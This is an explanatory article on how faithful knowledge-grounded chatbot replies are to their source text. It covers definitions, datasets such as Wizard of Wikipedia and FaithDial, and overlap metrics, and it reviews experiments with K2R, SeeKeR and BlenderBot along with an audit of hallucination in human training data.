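# Faithfulness of chatbot replies to the knowledge they are conditioned on

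## What does it mean for a reply to be faithful to the knowledge it was given?

A knowledge-grounded chatbot bases its replies on text from outside the model, such as a sentence from Wikipedia, a page of a product manual, or the results of a web search. The advantage is that readers can check a reply against that text. Researchers call the text behind a given reply the *knowledge* and the earlier messages of the conversation the *dialogue history*. A reply is *faithful* when all of its content follows from the knowledge. Papers also call such a reply *supported* or *attributable*. Content that the knowledge does not support is *hallucination*.

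Most of these terms, and the data behind them, date from 2018 to 2022, when researchers worked with small language models such as GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). The definitions apply to replies from any model.

### One turn of the conversation

A turn begins with retrieval: the system uses the last few messages as a search query and fetches some passages. A selection step then picks one sentence or passage from the results, although in some systems a language model writes the passage instead. The reply generator, itself a language model, takes the chosen knowledge together with the dialogue history and produces a reply word by word. Write $K_n$ for the knowledge at turn $n$, $H$ for the history and $w_1,\dots,w_T$ for the words of the reply. The generator gives the reply the probability

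$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid K_n, H)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, K_n, H).$$

The knowledge appears in every factor, so it can influence every word, but the formula doesn't require the words to follow from the knowledge. Training raises the probability of the replies that people wrote in the training conversations. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* that this teaches a model to mimic its data, which is a different goal from staying within a source.

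A reply can go wrong even when the search succeeds. *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from GPT-2. The other speaker has never been to New York City and asks to hear more about it. The model is given a relevant passage about the five boroughs and their consolidation into one city in 1898, but it replies that New York is the most populous state in the country, "with over 46,000 large metropolitan areas". The reply is fluent and roughly on topic, but the passage supports none of it.

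### Where the conversations come from

GPT-2 had been trained to converse on the dataset that most of this research uses. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) built it by pairing crowdworkers for 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, from Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the apprentice, plays a curious learner and sees no Wikipedia text. The other worker, the wizard, plays an expert. Before each message, the wizard sees the opening paragraphs of the top seven search results for the last two turns and the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's topic, about 61 candidate sentences in all. The wizard clicks the sentence most relevant to the reply they want to write, or "no sentence used" (chosen 6.2% of the time), and then writes the reply. The instructions tell wizards not to parrot the text but to use it in a relevant and fun reply.

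ParlAI's documentation page for the public *Wizard of Wikipedia* files lists a field called "checked_sentence" for the sentence the wizard clicked. Researchers normally treat that sentence as the knowledge when they train or test a reply generator on the dataset.

The click is limited evidence of faithfulness because it records only that the wizard found a sentence relevant, and nobody asked whether everything in the reply followed from it. In one published exchange about ice cream, the wizard opens with "Me too", a personal taste that an encyclopedia can't confirm, before giving a fact about bacon ice cream. The interface also allowed only one sentence per turn, so a wizard who drew on two had no way to mark the second. Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022) call the assumption that each context has a single relevant sentence "brittle".

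Still, the clicks let us separate choosing knowledge from using it. Dinan and colleagues compared two designs, scoring each by word overlap with the human wizard's reply on a scale of 0 to 100. The first used separately trained models for selection and writing, and the second trained the two jobs together. When the systems had to find their own sentence on familiar topics, the separate design scored 18.9 and the joint design 16.9. When both were given the sentence the human had clicked, the separate design scored 30.7 and the joint design 35.5. This reversal suggests that choosing good knowledge and using it are different skills, though overlap with a human reply doesn't measure faithfulness, since the human may have made things up too.

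Two other datasets appear alongside Wizard of Wikipedia in most of the literature. *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduces one of them, CMU-DoG, which contains 4,112 conversations about 30 films. The researchers divided a Wikipedia article on each film into four sections and showed workers one section at a time. In about half of the conversations, only one worker sees the document and tries to persuade the other to watch the film or to skip it. The rules forbid that worker to bring in personal knowledge. In the rest, both workers see the document.

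TopicalChat, which first appeared in 2019, covers eight broad topics. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023), in *Topical-Chat*, gave both workers reading sets made from Wikipedia introductions, fun facts from Reddit and Washington Post articles. The two sets sometimes matched and sometimes differed, and neither worker had a fixed role. Workers marked which section each message drew on, and could choose "Personal Knowledge". CMU-DoG's rules forbade some workers to go outside the text, but TopicalChat let any worker do so and mark it.

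The three datasets also differ in how much text a reply is conditioned on. In the final version of the paper that introduced the BEGIN benchmark, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues report that the knowledge averages 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, though Dziri and colleagues give 300 for TopicalChat in their audit of the same datasets. An annotator can quickly check a reply against 27 words, which is a large part of why so much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from Wizard of Wikipedia. Its short passages are also a large part of why that evidence may be a poor guide to systems that work from whole documents.

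### The definition

A formal definition comes from Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, who had crowdworkers correct the unfaithful replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. Treat the knowledge at turn $n$ as a set of statements, $K_n = \{k_1,\dots,k_j\}$. A reply $u_n$ is faithful if and only if

$$\exists\,\Gamma_n \subseteq K_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \varnothing,\ \text{such that } \Gamma_n \vDash u_n.$$

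For a reply to be faithful, the knowledge must contain one or more statements that together entail it. Entailment, written $\vDash$, means that the reply is true in every possible situation where those statements are true.

Faithfulness is a demanding standard because it applies to the whole reply. Suppose the knowledge describes Bob Ross as an American painter, art instructor and television host. The reply "He was an American painter and television host" is faithful. If the reply also said that he was fond of squirrels, it would be unfaithful, even though the knowledge supports the rest of it.

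The condition does not involve the dialogue history. Dziri and colleagues mention the history when they set up the problem, but only the knowledge can support a reply, so a reply can satisfy the definition even if it has nothing to do with what the other speaker said.

The requirement of at least one statement is meant to exclude replies that no knowledge supports. Read strictly, it still admits truisms, which need no support and so follow from any statement. Entailment does not apply to greetings or questions, because they are neither true nor false. In practice, annotators give such replies a separate label.

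### Faithful, true, relevant, engaging

A reply is faithful if the text it was given supports it, whether or not the reply is true. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues give "I think Justin Trudeau won the elections in 2015" as an example of a hallucinated reply. Trudeau did win, but the passage the reply was based on is about something else and doesn't support the claim. Conversely, if the knowledge gives the wrong year for the founding of Starbucks, a reply that repeats that year is faithful but false.

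Invented experiences count as hallucination on the same grounds. If a chatbot says "I've been to the hospital before," the knowledge it was given cannot support the claim, and the chatbot has never been to a hospital. The same sentence would be unremarkable from a person and might well be true. Opinions and feelings also count as hallucination unless the knowledge supports them.

Relevance is separate again. The New York reply was relevant and unfaithful. For the opposite case, Dziri and colleagues offer a speaker who loves Starbucks and asks whether the system has been there. The knowledge is that Starbucks was founded in Seattle in 1971. The reply recites that the original location is in Seattle, "which was founded in 1971", and never answers the question. They count it as entailed. (That takes a charitable reader, since on the most natural parse the sentence dates the city.)

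Faithfulness is also separate from how much people enjoy the conversation. Dinan and colleagues asked people to chat with their systems and rate from 1 to 5 how much they liked it. They also measured how far each partner's messages overlapped with the Wikipedia article on the topic. On familiar topics, the generator with access to knowledge had the highest overlap, 30.0, and a rating of 2.92. A system that used no knowledge and picked its messages from a store of human-written ones had an overlap of 19.8 and a rating of 3.33. Human partners had the lowest overlap, 11.1, and the highest rating, 4.13. These figures show that a system can use a lot of encyclopedia text and still not be very enjoyable to talk to. In one chat about showers, for example, the generator told its partner, "it is required manual transport of both fresh and waste water." The figures don't show that faithful replies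 bore people, because overlap is only a crude measure of faithfulness.

### Sorting replies into categories

Dziri, Milton and colleagues sorted replies into five categories when they audited the three datasets. Annotators chose a category by answering a short series of questions. They first checked whether the reply contained anything the knowledge did not support. If it did, they checked whether it also contained something the knowledge did support. If the reply contained nothing unsupported, they checked whether it conveyed any information and, if so, whether it responded to what the other speaker said. The examples below come from Wizard of Wikipedia.

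| Category | What puts a reply there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (entailment) | All of its information follows from the knowledge | Asked where dragons originated, the wizard is not sure, but knows that they are legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures |
| Partly hallucinated | Some content follows, some does not | The wizard agrees that people portray romance as impossible acts (unsupported), then adds that love covers many emotional and mental states (supported) |
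| Wholly hallucinated | None of the content follows | The knowledge describes the usual plot of time-travel stories; the wizard names a favourite Harry Potter story |
| Generic | Too vague to convey information | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The content follows, but the reply does not fit the conversation | The other speaker cannot find a job and asks what the wizard does; the wizard explains what marketing is for |

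Two of these categories, entailment and uncooperative, satisfy the formal definition. An uncooperative reply is faithful to the source but responds poorly to the other speaker, so whether a percentage for "entailment" includes such replies depends on the paper. Partly hallucinated replies are unfaithful, even when most of their words come straight from the source.

The first version of BEGIN, a benchmark for testing automatic measures of faithfulness, sorted replies into five categories in 2021: entailment, hallucination, contradiction, off-topic and generic. The final version, in 2022, has three: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. Hallucinated, contradictory and off-topic replies now all count as not attributable. Dziri and colleagues had already noted that the five original labels were not always mutually exclusive. Agreement on the questions in the first version was low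 to moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some 71% of the off-topic replies in the development set possibly contained hallucinated information as well, and direct contradictions made up just 0.6% of that set. In one case, the passage described a neurosurgeon only as "he", and the reply gave a medical specialty to somebody called Oppenheimer, which could have been a hallucination about the surgeon or a remark about a different man. The rater chose off-topic, but the reply was unsupported under either reading.

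The merger loses some detail. A reply with one unsupported clause and a reply that is entirely made up both count as not attributable, because under the instructions *any* unsupported information is enough. A system that improves from the second kind of reply to the first therefore scores no better.

### Copying and restating

The easiest way to write a faithful reply is to copy the knowledge. Researchers call a reply *extractive* when it reuses the wording of the knowledge and *abstractive* when it gives the meaning in other words. In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues distinguish the two using two measures from research on summaries. Coverage is the percentage of the reply's words that also occur in the knowledge. Density is the average length of the stretches the reply copies from it. Coverage is similar in Wizard of Wikipedia and FaithDial, but density is often high in Wizard of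 Wikipedia and always low in FaithDial, because its editors were told to paraphrase. In one FaithDial example, the knowledge is that a wider audience came to the internet only in 1995, once restrictions on commercial traffic had gone. The reply says that more people started using it that year after some restrictions were lifted.

Paraphrase makes faithfulness harder to judge, and FaithDial's list of acceptable techniques goes beyond the formal definition. A writer may rephrase "She finished some of her work" as "She did not finish all of her work". Most listeners would draw that inference, but the first sentence does not entail the second, because somebody who finished everything also finished some of it. The list also allows common-sense knowledge, which comes from outside the text. Human annotators evidently apply a standard closer to what a reasonable reader would accept based on the passage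 than to strict logical consequence.

### The surfing exchange

An exchange from FaithDial illustrates the rules. A speaker would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The knowledge is one sentence defining surfing as a water sport in which the surfer rides the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The annotators labelled the original reply, taken as a whole, a partial hallucination. The table analyses both versions of the reply part by part.

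| Version | Part of the reply | How it stands to the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The wizard loves to surf | Unsupported: a personal claim |
| Original | Surfing means riding the forward face of a moving wave | Supported, mostly in the original wording |
| Original | Doing so is exhilarating | Unsupported: an opinion |
| Original | Are there many sharks near you? | A question, with no claim to check |
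| Corrected | The wizard cannot surf, being a virtual bot | Not in the knowledge, but FaithDial's rules call for it |
| Corrected | Sorry to hear about the fear of sharks | Comes from the dialogue history; the rules allow empathy |
| Corrected | A surfer rides the forward or deep face of a wave, which typically brings them close to the shore | Supported, in new words |

FaithDial casts the wizard as a bot that may inform people only from the knowledge, must phrase it conversationally, and must admit when the knowledge does not contain the answer. The corrected reply's opening follows from these rules. But the corrected reply fails the formal definition, because a sentence about surfing does not entail that the speaker is a bot or that anyone fears sharks. The annotators applied the definition with some exemptions for honesty and politeness. The exemptions are sensible, but an automatic checker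 that looked for strict entailment would reject replies that FaithDial treats as exemplary.

In the next turn, a single added word makes a claim unsupported. The knowledge is that waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes, or in rivers as a standing wave or tidal bore. The original wizard mentions a hidden cove nearby, which is invented, and says that such waves are found mainly in the *Pacific* ocean. Without "Pacific", the second claim would have followed from the knowledge. The annotators labelled the reply a hallucination rather than a partial hallucination. The corrected version drops the cove and suggests lakes and rivers, "which have a phenomenon called standing waves". On one reading of the knowledge, standing waves occur only in rivers, in which case even the correction goes slightly too far.

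## Does the reply generator use the knowledge sentence it is handed?

A reply generator can misuse the knowledge it is given in two ways. It can ignore the knowledge and write only from the dialogue history and its training, as GPT-2 did when it was given a passage about the five boroughs and called New York the most populous state. It can also use the knowledge but add something unsupported, as the wizard did by defining surfing correctly and then calling it exhilarating. Fixing one failure may not fix the other, since a generator that copies its knowledge sentence into every reply may still add unsupported claims.

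Most of the direct evidence comes from systems that one laboratory, Facebook AI Research (later part of Meta AI), built in 2021 and 2022. The generators in these systems generally used the sentence they received. They left it out often enough to matter, but finding the right sentence was a bigger problem for the systems.

### Counting shared words

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, introduced a score called Knowledge F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the knowledge. Let $|u|$ be the number of words in the reply, $|K|$ the number in the knowledge, and $c$ the number they have in common. Then

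$$P=\frac{c}{|u|},\qquad R=\frac{c}{|K|},\qquad \text{Knowledge F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{|u|+|K|}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the knowledge. Recall, $R$, is the share of the knowledge's words that also occur in the reply. Their harmonic mean is high only when both are high. Papers report it multiplied by 100 and averaged over many replies.

In this formula, $K$ is the sentence that the human wizard clicked, even if the system under test never received it. So when a system finds its own text, a low score can mean either that the generator ignored a good sentence or that it stuck closely to a different one. Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Reason first, then respond*, separated the two cases with a second score. It uses the same formula, but $K$ is the knowledge that the system itself predicted.

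One of their examples shows how far the two scores can diverge. A speaker with a new husky puppy supposes that huskies are working dogs in the north. The human wizard chose a 19-word sentence about sled dogs hauling supplies in the Arctic. The system predicted the knowledge sentence "Huskies are used in sled dog racing" and replied, "Yes, they are used for sled racing." The seven-word reply shares only "for" and "sled" with the wizard's sentence, so its Knowledge F1 is $4/26$, or 15%. It shares four words with the sentence the system predicted, which gives $8/14$, or 57%.

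Neither score has an obvious target value. A reply that copies the knowledge word for word gets 100, but the replies that human wizards wrote in Wizard of Wikipedia average 35.9, and those in CMU-DoG, where the knowledge is a whole section of an article, average 5.2. One wrong word can also make a sentence false while barely changing either score.

### What retrieval changes

The simplest test of whether knowledge matters is to compare systems with and without it. Shuster and colleagues trained versions of BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, on Wizard of Wikipedia. A version that saw only the dialogue history had a Knowledge F1 of 17.7. A version that also retrieved five passages from the whole of Wikipedia scored 26.0, and one that received the wizard's sentence scored 61.2. When given the right sentence, BART reused far more of its wording than the human wizards had. Much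 of the drop from 61.2 to 26.0 is presumably due to having to find the sentence.

Researchers from the laboratory then judged 100 replies from each of several systems, on topics absent from the training data. They found hallucinations in 68.2% of replies from BART without retrieval and in 7.9% to 21.5% of replies from the versions with retrieval. BART without retrieval told a fan of Thierry Henry that the footballer was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, while BART with retrieval gave his birth year as 1977 and called him French.

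For these percentages, the annotators counted a reply as a "hallucination" if it was factually wrong or jumbled ideas together, whether or not the retrieved text supported it. The results are therefore good evidence that retrieval made replies more accurate, but weaker evidence that the replies stayed within the text.

Raising the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 25 increased hallucination from 7.9% to 19.8% in one design and from 17.0% to 21.5% in another. In the second design, the replies also became more similar to the human wizard's, but their Knowledge F1 fell.

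RAG-Token's rate may have risen from 17.0% to 21.5% because it blends passages, as it can draw on a different one for each word of a reply. A sentence that combines several passages can be unsupported even though every fragment has a source. RAG-Sequence instead calculates the probability of a whole reply from each passage separately, and annotators found hallucination in only 9.6% of its replies with five passages. But blending can't fully explain the problem, because the design with the lowest rate (7.9%) also lets the generator use every passage at once.

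### Writing the knowledge first

A retrieval-augmented generator has to find the relevant part of several passages and turn it into conversation in a single step. Adolphs and colleagues split the job in two and called the result K2R, short for "Knowledge to Response":

1. A knowledge model reads the dialogue history, retrieves Wikipedia passages and writes one knowledge sentence. Its training target is the sentence that the human wizard clicked.
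2. A response model reads the history with that sentence appended between special markers, and writes the reply. During training it receives the wizard's sentence, and in use it receives the predicted one.

The response model receives no retrieved passages, so anything it adds to the knowledge sentence must come from the conversation history or its training. The table gives the results on Wizard of Wikipedia for topics that also occur in the training data. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the words of the human wizard's reply.

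| System | Knowledge F1 | Overlap with predicted knowledge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without knowledge | 17.4 | none predicted | 14.7 |
| BART with retrieval, in one step | 26.1 | none predicted | 11.5 |
| K2R | 29.2 | 76.4 | 17.9 |
| K2R, with one model doing both steps | 27.3 | 67.8 | 18.3 |
| K2R, given the wizard's sentence | 68.6 | 68.6 | 8.1 |

K2R raised Knowledge F1 only modestly over the one-step system, from 26.1 to 29.2. The response model's replies overlapped heavily with the sentence it received (76.4), so the low 29.2 comes mainly from the knowledge model predicting a different sentence from the one the wizard clicked. When the researchers supplied the wizard's sentence instead, Knowledge F1 more than doubled.

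When K2R predicts a different sentence from the one the wizard chose, its sentence is sometimes as good or better. Asked what IQ a genius has, K2R predicted a sentence saying that genius has no scientifically precise definition, which answers the question better than the general description the wizard chose. In a chat about blue skies, the wizard chose a sentence about *Blue Skies*, a 1946 musical film, while K2R predicted one about why the sky looks blue. But when a speaker asked about the work of two particular psychologists, K2R produced a general definition of psychology, so a response model that used that sentence faithfully would still have failed to answer.

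The knowledge model also writes its sentence word by word, so the sentence may not appear in Wikipedia. Overlap between the reply and this predicted sentence shows whether the reply generator used it, but doesn't establish that the sentence itself came from a source.

Expert annotators judged the first 100 turns of the test set with unfamiliar topics, using the same questions as the retrieval study. They found hallucination in 7% of K2R's replies and 16% of the one-step system's. They rated 53% of K2R's replies as engaging, compared with 66% of the one-step system's. With 100 replies per system, each gap is about twice its standard error, so either could be due to chance.

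The hallucination ratings are close to those in the earlier study, where BART without retrieval got 68.2% and RAG-Token with five passages got 17.0%. The corresponding systems here got 64% and 16%. But the engagingness ratings differ widely, with BART without retrieval scoring 85.5% in the earlier study and 52% here. Comparisons of engagingness between papers are therefore close to worthless, and even the comparison between K2R and the one-step system calls for some caution.

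### When the knowledge is a short answer

Overlap scores can't measure how often a generator ignores its knowledge outright. A test with short factual answers comes closer, because it is easy to check whether an answer appears in a reply. Adolphs and colleagues replaced K2R's knowledge model with a question-answering model and gave the system questions that people had typed into Google. They kept the response model from the Wizard of Wikipedia experiments without retraining it.

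The response model included the predicted answer in 76.0% of its replies. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, the model included it at about the same rate, 75.5%.

The researchers then changed how the system picks its reply. A generator using beam search keeps several partial replies as it writes and ends with a ranked list of complete ones. They widened the beam from 3 candidates to 30 and added a filter that chose the highest-ranked candidate containing the predicted answer, if there was one. The answer then appeared in 96.8% of replies. The response model could nearly always write a reply that used its knowledge, but it didn't always rank that reply first.

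The filter also recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost in the response step. The question-answering model alone answered 46.7% of the questions correctly. Rewriting its answers as conversation lowered that to 39.0%, and adding the filter raised it to 46.3%.

One explanation for some of the dropped answers is that the response model had learned from full Wikipedia sentences but was now given fragments such as "2014". K2R did much better in a fantasy text-adventure game, where the predicted phrase or answer appeared in at least 98.9% of test replies. The researchers had no annotated knowledge for the game's ordinary conversation, so they took a noun phrase from each human reply and treated it as the knowledge. The phrase therefore always appeared in the reply that the model was trained to imitate. The games and the Google questions differ in many ways, so this comparison is only suggestive,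 but it fits the idea that a generator uses its knowledge about as reliably as the people in its training data did.

The question test also complicates the worry about engagingness. Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies to questions placed after a related conversation. They found K2R more engaging than the one-step retrieval system in 71.8% of pairs and preferred it to the bare question-answering model in 66.9%. People may find a fact more engaging when they have asked for it.

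### Setting how far to rely on the knowledge

K2R's perplexity on Wizard of Wikipedia was worse than that of BART given no knowledge. Adolphs and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The response model was trained only on correct knowledge, so it put most of its probability on the words of the predicted knowledge sentence, even when the human wizard had talked about something else.

Their remedy, confidence-score conditioning, deliberately puts wrong knowledge into the training data. For each training example, they draw a number $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and, with probability $1-p$, replace the wizard's sentence with a random wrong one. They also give the response model $10p$, rounded to a whole number, so an example marked 8 has correct knowledge about 80% of the time. The model can thus learn how much to rely on the knowledge at each score, and whoever runs the system later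 chooses the score.

| Setting | Overlap with predicted knowledge | Knowledge F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.9 | 22.4 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 57.0 | 26.4 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 64.2 | 27.2 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 66.8 | 27.2 | 14.3 |

Every row uses the same knowledge model, so the rise in overlap from 37.9 to 66.8 comes from the number alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reply generator uses the knowledge than a comparison between two systems that differ in several respects would be.

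Overlap rises unevenly with the setting, mostly between 0 and 2, even though four in five training examples marked 2 contained wrong knowledge. This is probably because a randomly chosen sentence is usually off topic, so the model could learn to use any sentence that fitted the conversation and ignore the rest. If so, the training does little to stop the model from using a sentence that is on topic but wrong. Even at the top setting, overlap was below ordinary K2R's 76.4 and Knowledge F1 was also lower, but perplexity was much better.

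### Swapping the knowledge

High overlap doesn't prove that a generator used the knowledge sentence it was given, because it might have written the same words anyway. In the husky conversation, BART was given no knowledge sentence and replied, "Yes, they are used for sled dog racing." That reply scores 67 for overlap with the sentence K2R predicted, compared with 57 for K2R's own reply.

Swapping the knowledge sentence avoids this problem. Adolphs and colleagues kept the husky conversation and the response model fixed, but replaced the predicted knowledge sentence with an invented one, in which companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The reply became, "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks." Since only the knowledge sentence had changed, it must have caused the difference in the reply.

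The new reply is false but faithful, since it follows from the sentence the model received. A generator that closely follows the knowledge it is given will also follow incorrect knowledge, so whatever supplies the sentence has to guard against errors.

Another swap shows a generator both using the knowledge and adding to it. In the text-adventure game, somebody asks a farmer how he is, and the researchers swapped in the single word "truck" as the knowledge for his reply. The farmer said that he was working hard to feed his family but that it had been difficult with the truck not running. The word clearly shaped the reply, but it doesn't support the claims about a breakdown or a family. The researchers chose these examples themselves, so the examples show that swaps can work but not how often.

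Work from 2026 applies the same idea to newer models, mostly in question answering. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a language model instructed to answer only from the context. When the context consisted of three true passages on other subjects, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer from memory. It also scored about six percentage points lower with properly retrieved passages than with no context, though the instruction had to differ when there was no context, so the two conditions don't match exactly. For example, with no context it answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with retrieved passages that lacked the fact it replied that there was not enough information. This model kept almost entirely to the context and lost some correct answers as a result, whereas K2R's response model left its knowledge out of a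 quarter of its replies.

Off-topic passages are an easy case, for the same reason random sentences were in K2R's training. *CUE-R* (2026) sets out a finer test that removes, replaces or duplicates a single retrieved passage, preferably one the model has cited. The replacement can be a random passage, one that resembles the question, or one that closely resembles the original passage but doesn't support the answer. The last kind is the hardest, because a model can't reject it on topic alone.

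*CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, on writing replies to hateful and misleading messages in exchanges of several turns. The model worked with no added knowledge, with knowledge chosen by experts, or with the five best passages from a search. Replies based on the searched passages scored 0.888 for similarity to the experts' own replies, nearly as high as the 0.895 for replies based on expert-chosen knowledge. But the search-based replies scored lower when checked against the experts' knowledge, which the model had not seen. As in K2R, the replies followed the text the model was given. Adding knowledge also made the replies slightly less responsive to the messages they answered.

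### Finding the step that failed

Splitting a chatbot into steps makes it possible to trace a bad reply to the step that caused it. SeeKeR, which Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022) describe in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, adds web search to K2R's two steps. A single language model writes a search query, copies the most relevant phrases or sentences from the top five documents, and then writes the reply. The copying step is stricter than K2R's knowledge step because its training targets come from the documents.

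SeeKeR was tested on Wizard of the Internet, a dataset like Wizard of Wikipedia in which the human expert searches the web. It had a Knowledge F1 of 8.3 with its own searches, 12.7 when given the documents the human had used, and 21.6 when given the exact sentences. Its replies therefore overlap less with the human's knowledge both when it does its own searching and when it picks its own sentence. K2R scored 68.6 on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the two datasets have different knowledge and different human replies, so the gap is weak evidence that SeeKeR's generator is worse.

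Individual failures are easier to interpret. In one conversation, SeeKeR said the film director Wong Kar-wai was born in 1956. The reply generator had correctly used the knowledge it was given, which came from IMDb, but Wikipedia gives 1958. In another, the vague query "when was sorry created" returned unsuitable knowledge. A version of SeeKeR that completes text instead of chatting named Terry Teachout as the author of *The New Jim Crow*, which Michelle Alexander wrote. The retrieved page mentioned both writers, and the system mixed them up.

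SeeKeR's overall advantage over BlenderBot 2, an earlier chatbot that searches the web but writes its reply directly from the documents, is less clear than its first results suggested. Crowdworkers found 3.9% of SeeKeR's turns factually incorrect, against 4.2% of BlenderBot 2's, and rated 90.4% of its turns engaging, against 83.5%. Later that year, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reported new ratings of the same two systems in the same kind of conversation, and both results reversed. SeeKeR was factually incorrect in 3.8% of turns, against 3.1% for BlenderBot 2, and engaging in 84.0%, against 92.5%. It kept only its advantage in showing knowledge, which it did in 41.0% of turns, against 22.9%.

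BlenderBot 3 scales SeeKeR's design up to as many as 175 billion parameters and adds steps that decide whether to search and store facts about the other speaker. Its knowledge step is again trained to copy directly from documents, to keep that step from inventing information. In the new ratings, the largest version was factually incorrect in 2.1% of turns. When the search results were poor, copying from them put outdated, wrong or oddly formatted information into the system's answers about current events.

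*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) is the best source for a count of failures by step. Crowdworkers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. They marked each reply as good or said what would have improved it: a better search query, more attention to relevant search results, or some other change to the reply. If they chose the search results, they also picked out the relevant part. The table combines the paper's figures with the results for BlenderBot 3, as percentages of replies.

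| System | Good reply | Search query at fault | Search results at fault | Reply at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 (cannot search) | 24.8 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 22.8 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 33.2 | 12.1 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| SeeKeR | 49.3 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| SeeKeR, trained on corrections to each step | 56.7 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175B | 64.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 8.2 |

These are users' opinions about causes, and they can be wrong. BlenderBot 1, in the first row, can't search, yet users blamed its search query for 11.9% of its replies, about as often as they did for the systems that can. The rows also add up to less than 100%. "Search results at fault" covers two different problems, because the system may have selected the wrong passage, or it may have had the right one and failed to use it.

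Differences between the rows are more reliable than the figures in any one row. SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 had almost the same rate of query errors, but SeeKeR had a third fewer search-result errors, as one would expect if picking out a sentence first helps. Training SeeKeR gave firmer evidence that the labels track something real about the steps. Training it on users' corrections to each step reduced query errors from 11.9% to 8.6% and search-result errors from 12.5% to 10.5%, while training it only on better final replies barely changed them, at 11.1% and 12.7%. BlenderBot 2 has no separate knowledge step to correct, and training it on corrections reduced query errors but left search-result errors slightly higher, at 20.8%.

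Knowledge can also be lost between search and reply, a case none of these categories covers. A system with limited room in its prompt has to trim or drop some of what it retrieved. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this in questions whose answers depend on several Wikipedia paragraphs. Among questions for which the search had found every necessary paragraph, trimming removed the answer 27% of the time. Replies scored 0.61 for word overlap with the correct answer when that answer survived trimming, and 0.20 when it didn't. Anyone who compared the second group of replies with the search results would wrongly conclude that the generator had received the answer and not used it.

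## Do unfaithful replies come from the training data or from the model?

A reply generator that adds unsupported claims may have learned to do so from the human conversations it was trained on. Until 2022, researchers had mostly tried to fix the generator without checking the conversations. Dziri and colleagues audited them using the five reply categories described earlier. By their count, more than 60% of the human replies in each of Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat contain something the knowledge doesn't support. They also found that GPT-2 hallucinated even more often than the people it had learned from, so the training data can't be the whole explanation.

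### The audit

Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset. They had practised with the researchers beforehand and written out their reasons for 50 labels. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 on CMU-DoG and 0.83 on TopicalChat. The table gives their results as percentages of human replies.

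| Dataset | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Both kinds together | Entailment | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| TopicalChat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, where the knowledge is short enough to check quickly, and found hallucination in 74.4% of them. On 500 replies that three workers labelled separately, kappa was 0.75. The expert sample is small, but its margin of error is only about 7 points, too little to explain the gap between the experts' 62.0% and the crowdworkers' 74.4%. The two groups probably used different standards for what counts as hallucination. In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues report a rate of 71.4% from the crowdworkers who later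 corrected conversations from the dataset.

The audit left out replies for which the wizard had clicked no sentence. In most of the replies it included, the wizard went beyond the chosen sentence.

The three totals are close, but people made different kinds of errors in each dataset. Wizards usually mixed supported and unsupported material, while CMU-DoG workers usually left out the knowledge altogether. Text length may be part of the reason, since CMU-DoG workers had a whole section of an article to read rather than one sentence. In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues link longer knowledge to more hallucination, arguing that people have trouble navigating and absorbing a long text.

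### What people add

The annotators also labeled each reply by its function in the conversation, using Verbal Response Modes, a scheme that William Stiles published in 1992. A reply can have more than one label.

| Label | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals opinions, feelings or experiences | Science fiction is an amazing genre |
| Edification | States something objective | Recycling includes metal and plastic |
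| Advisement | Tries to guide the listener's behaviour | You should be patient to succeed |
| Confirmation | Agrees, disagrees or compares experiences | I agree that love covers many emotional states |
| Question | Asks for information or guidance | What is your favourite song? |
| Acknowledgement | Shows only that the message arrived | "Mmm. OK" |

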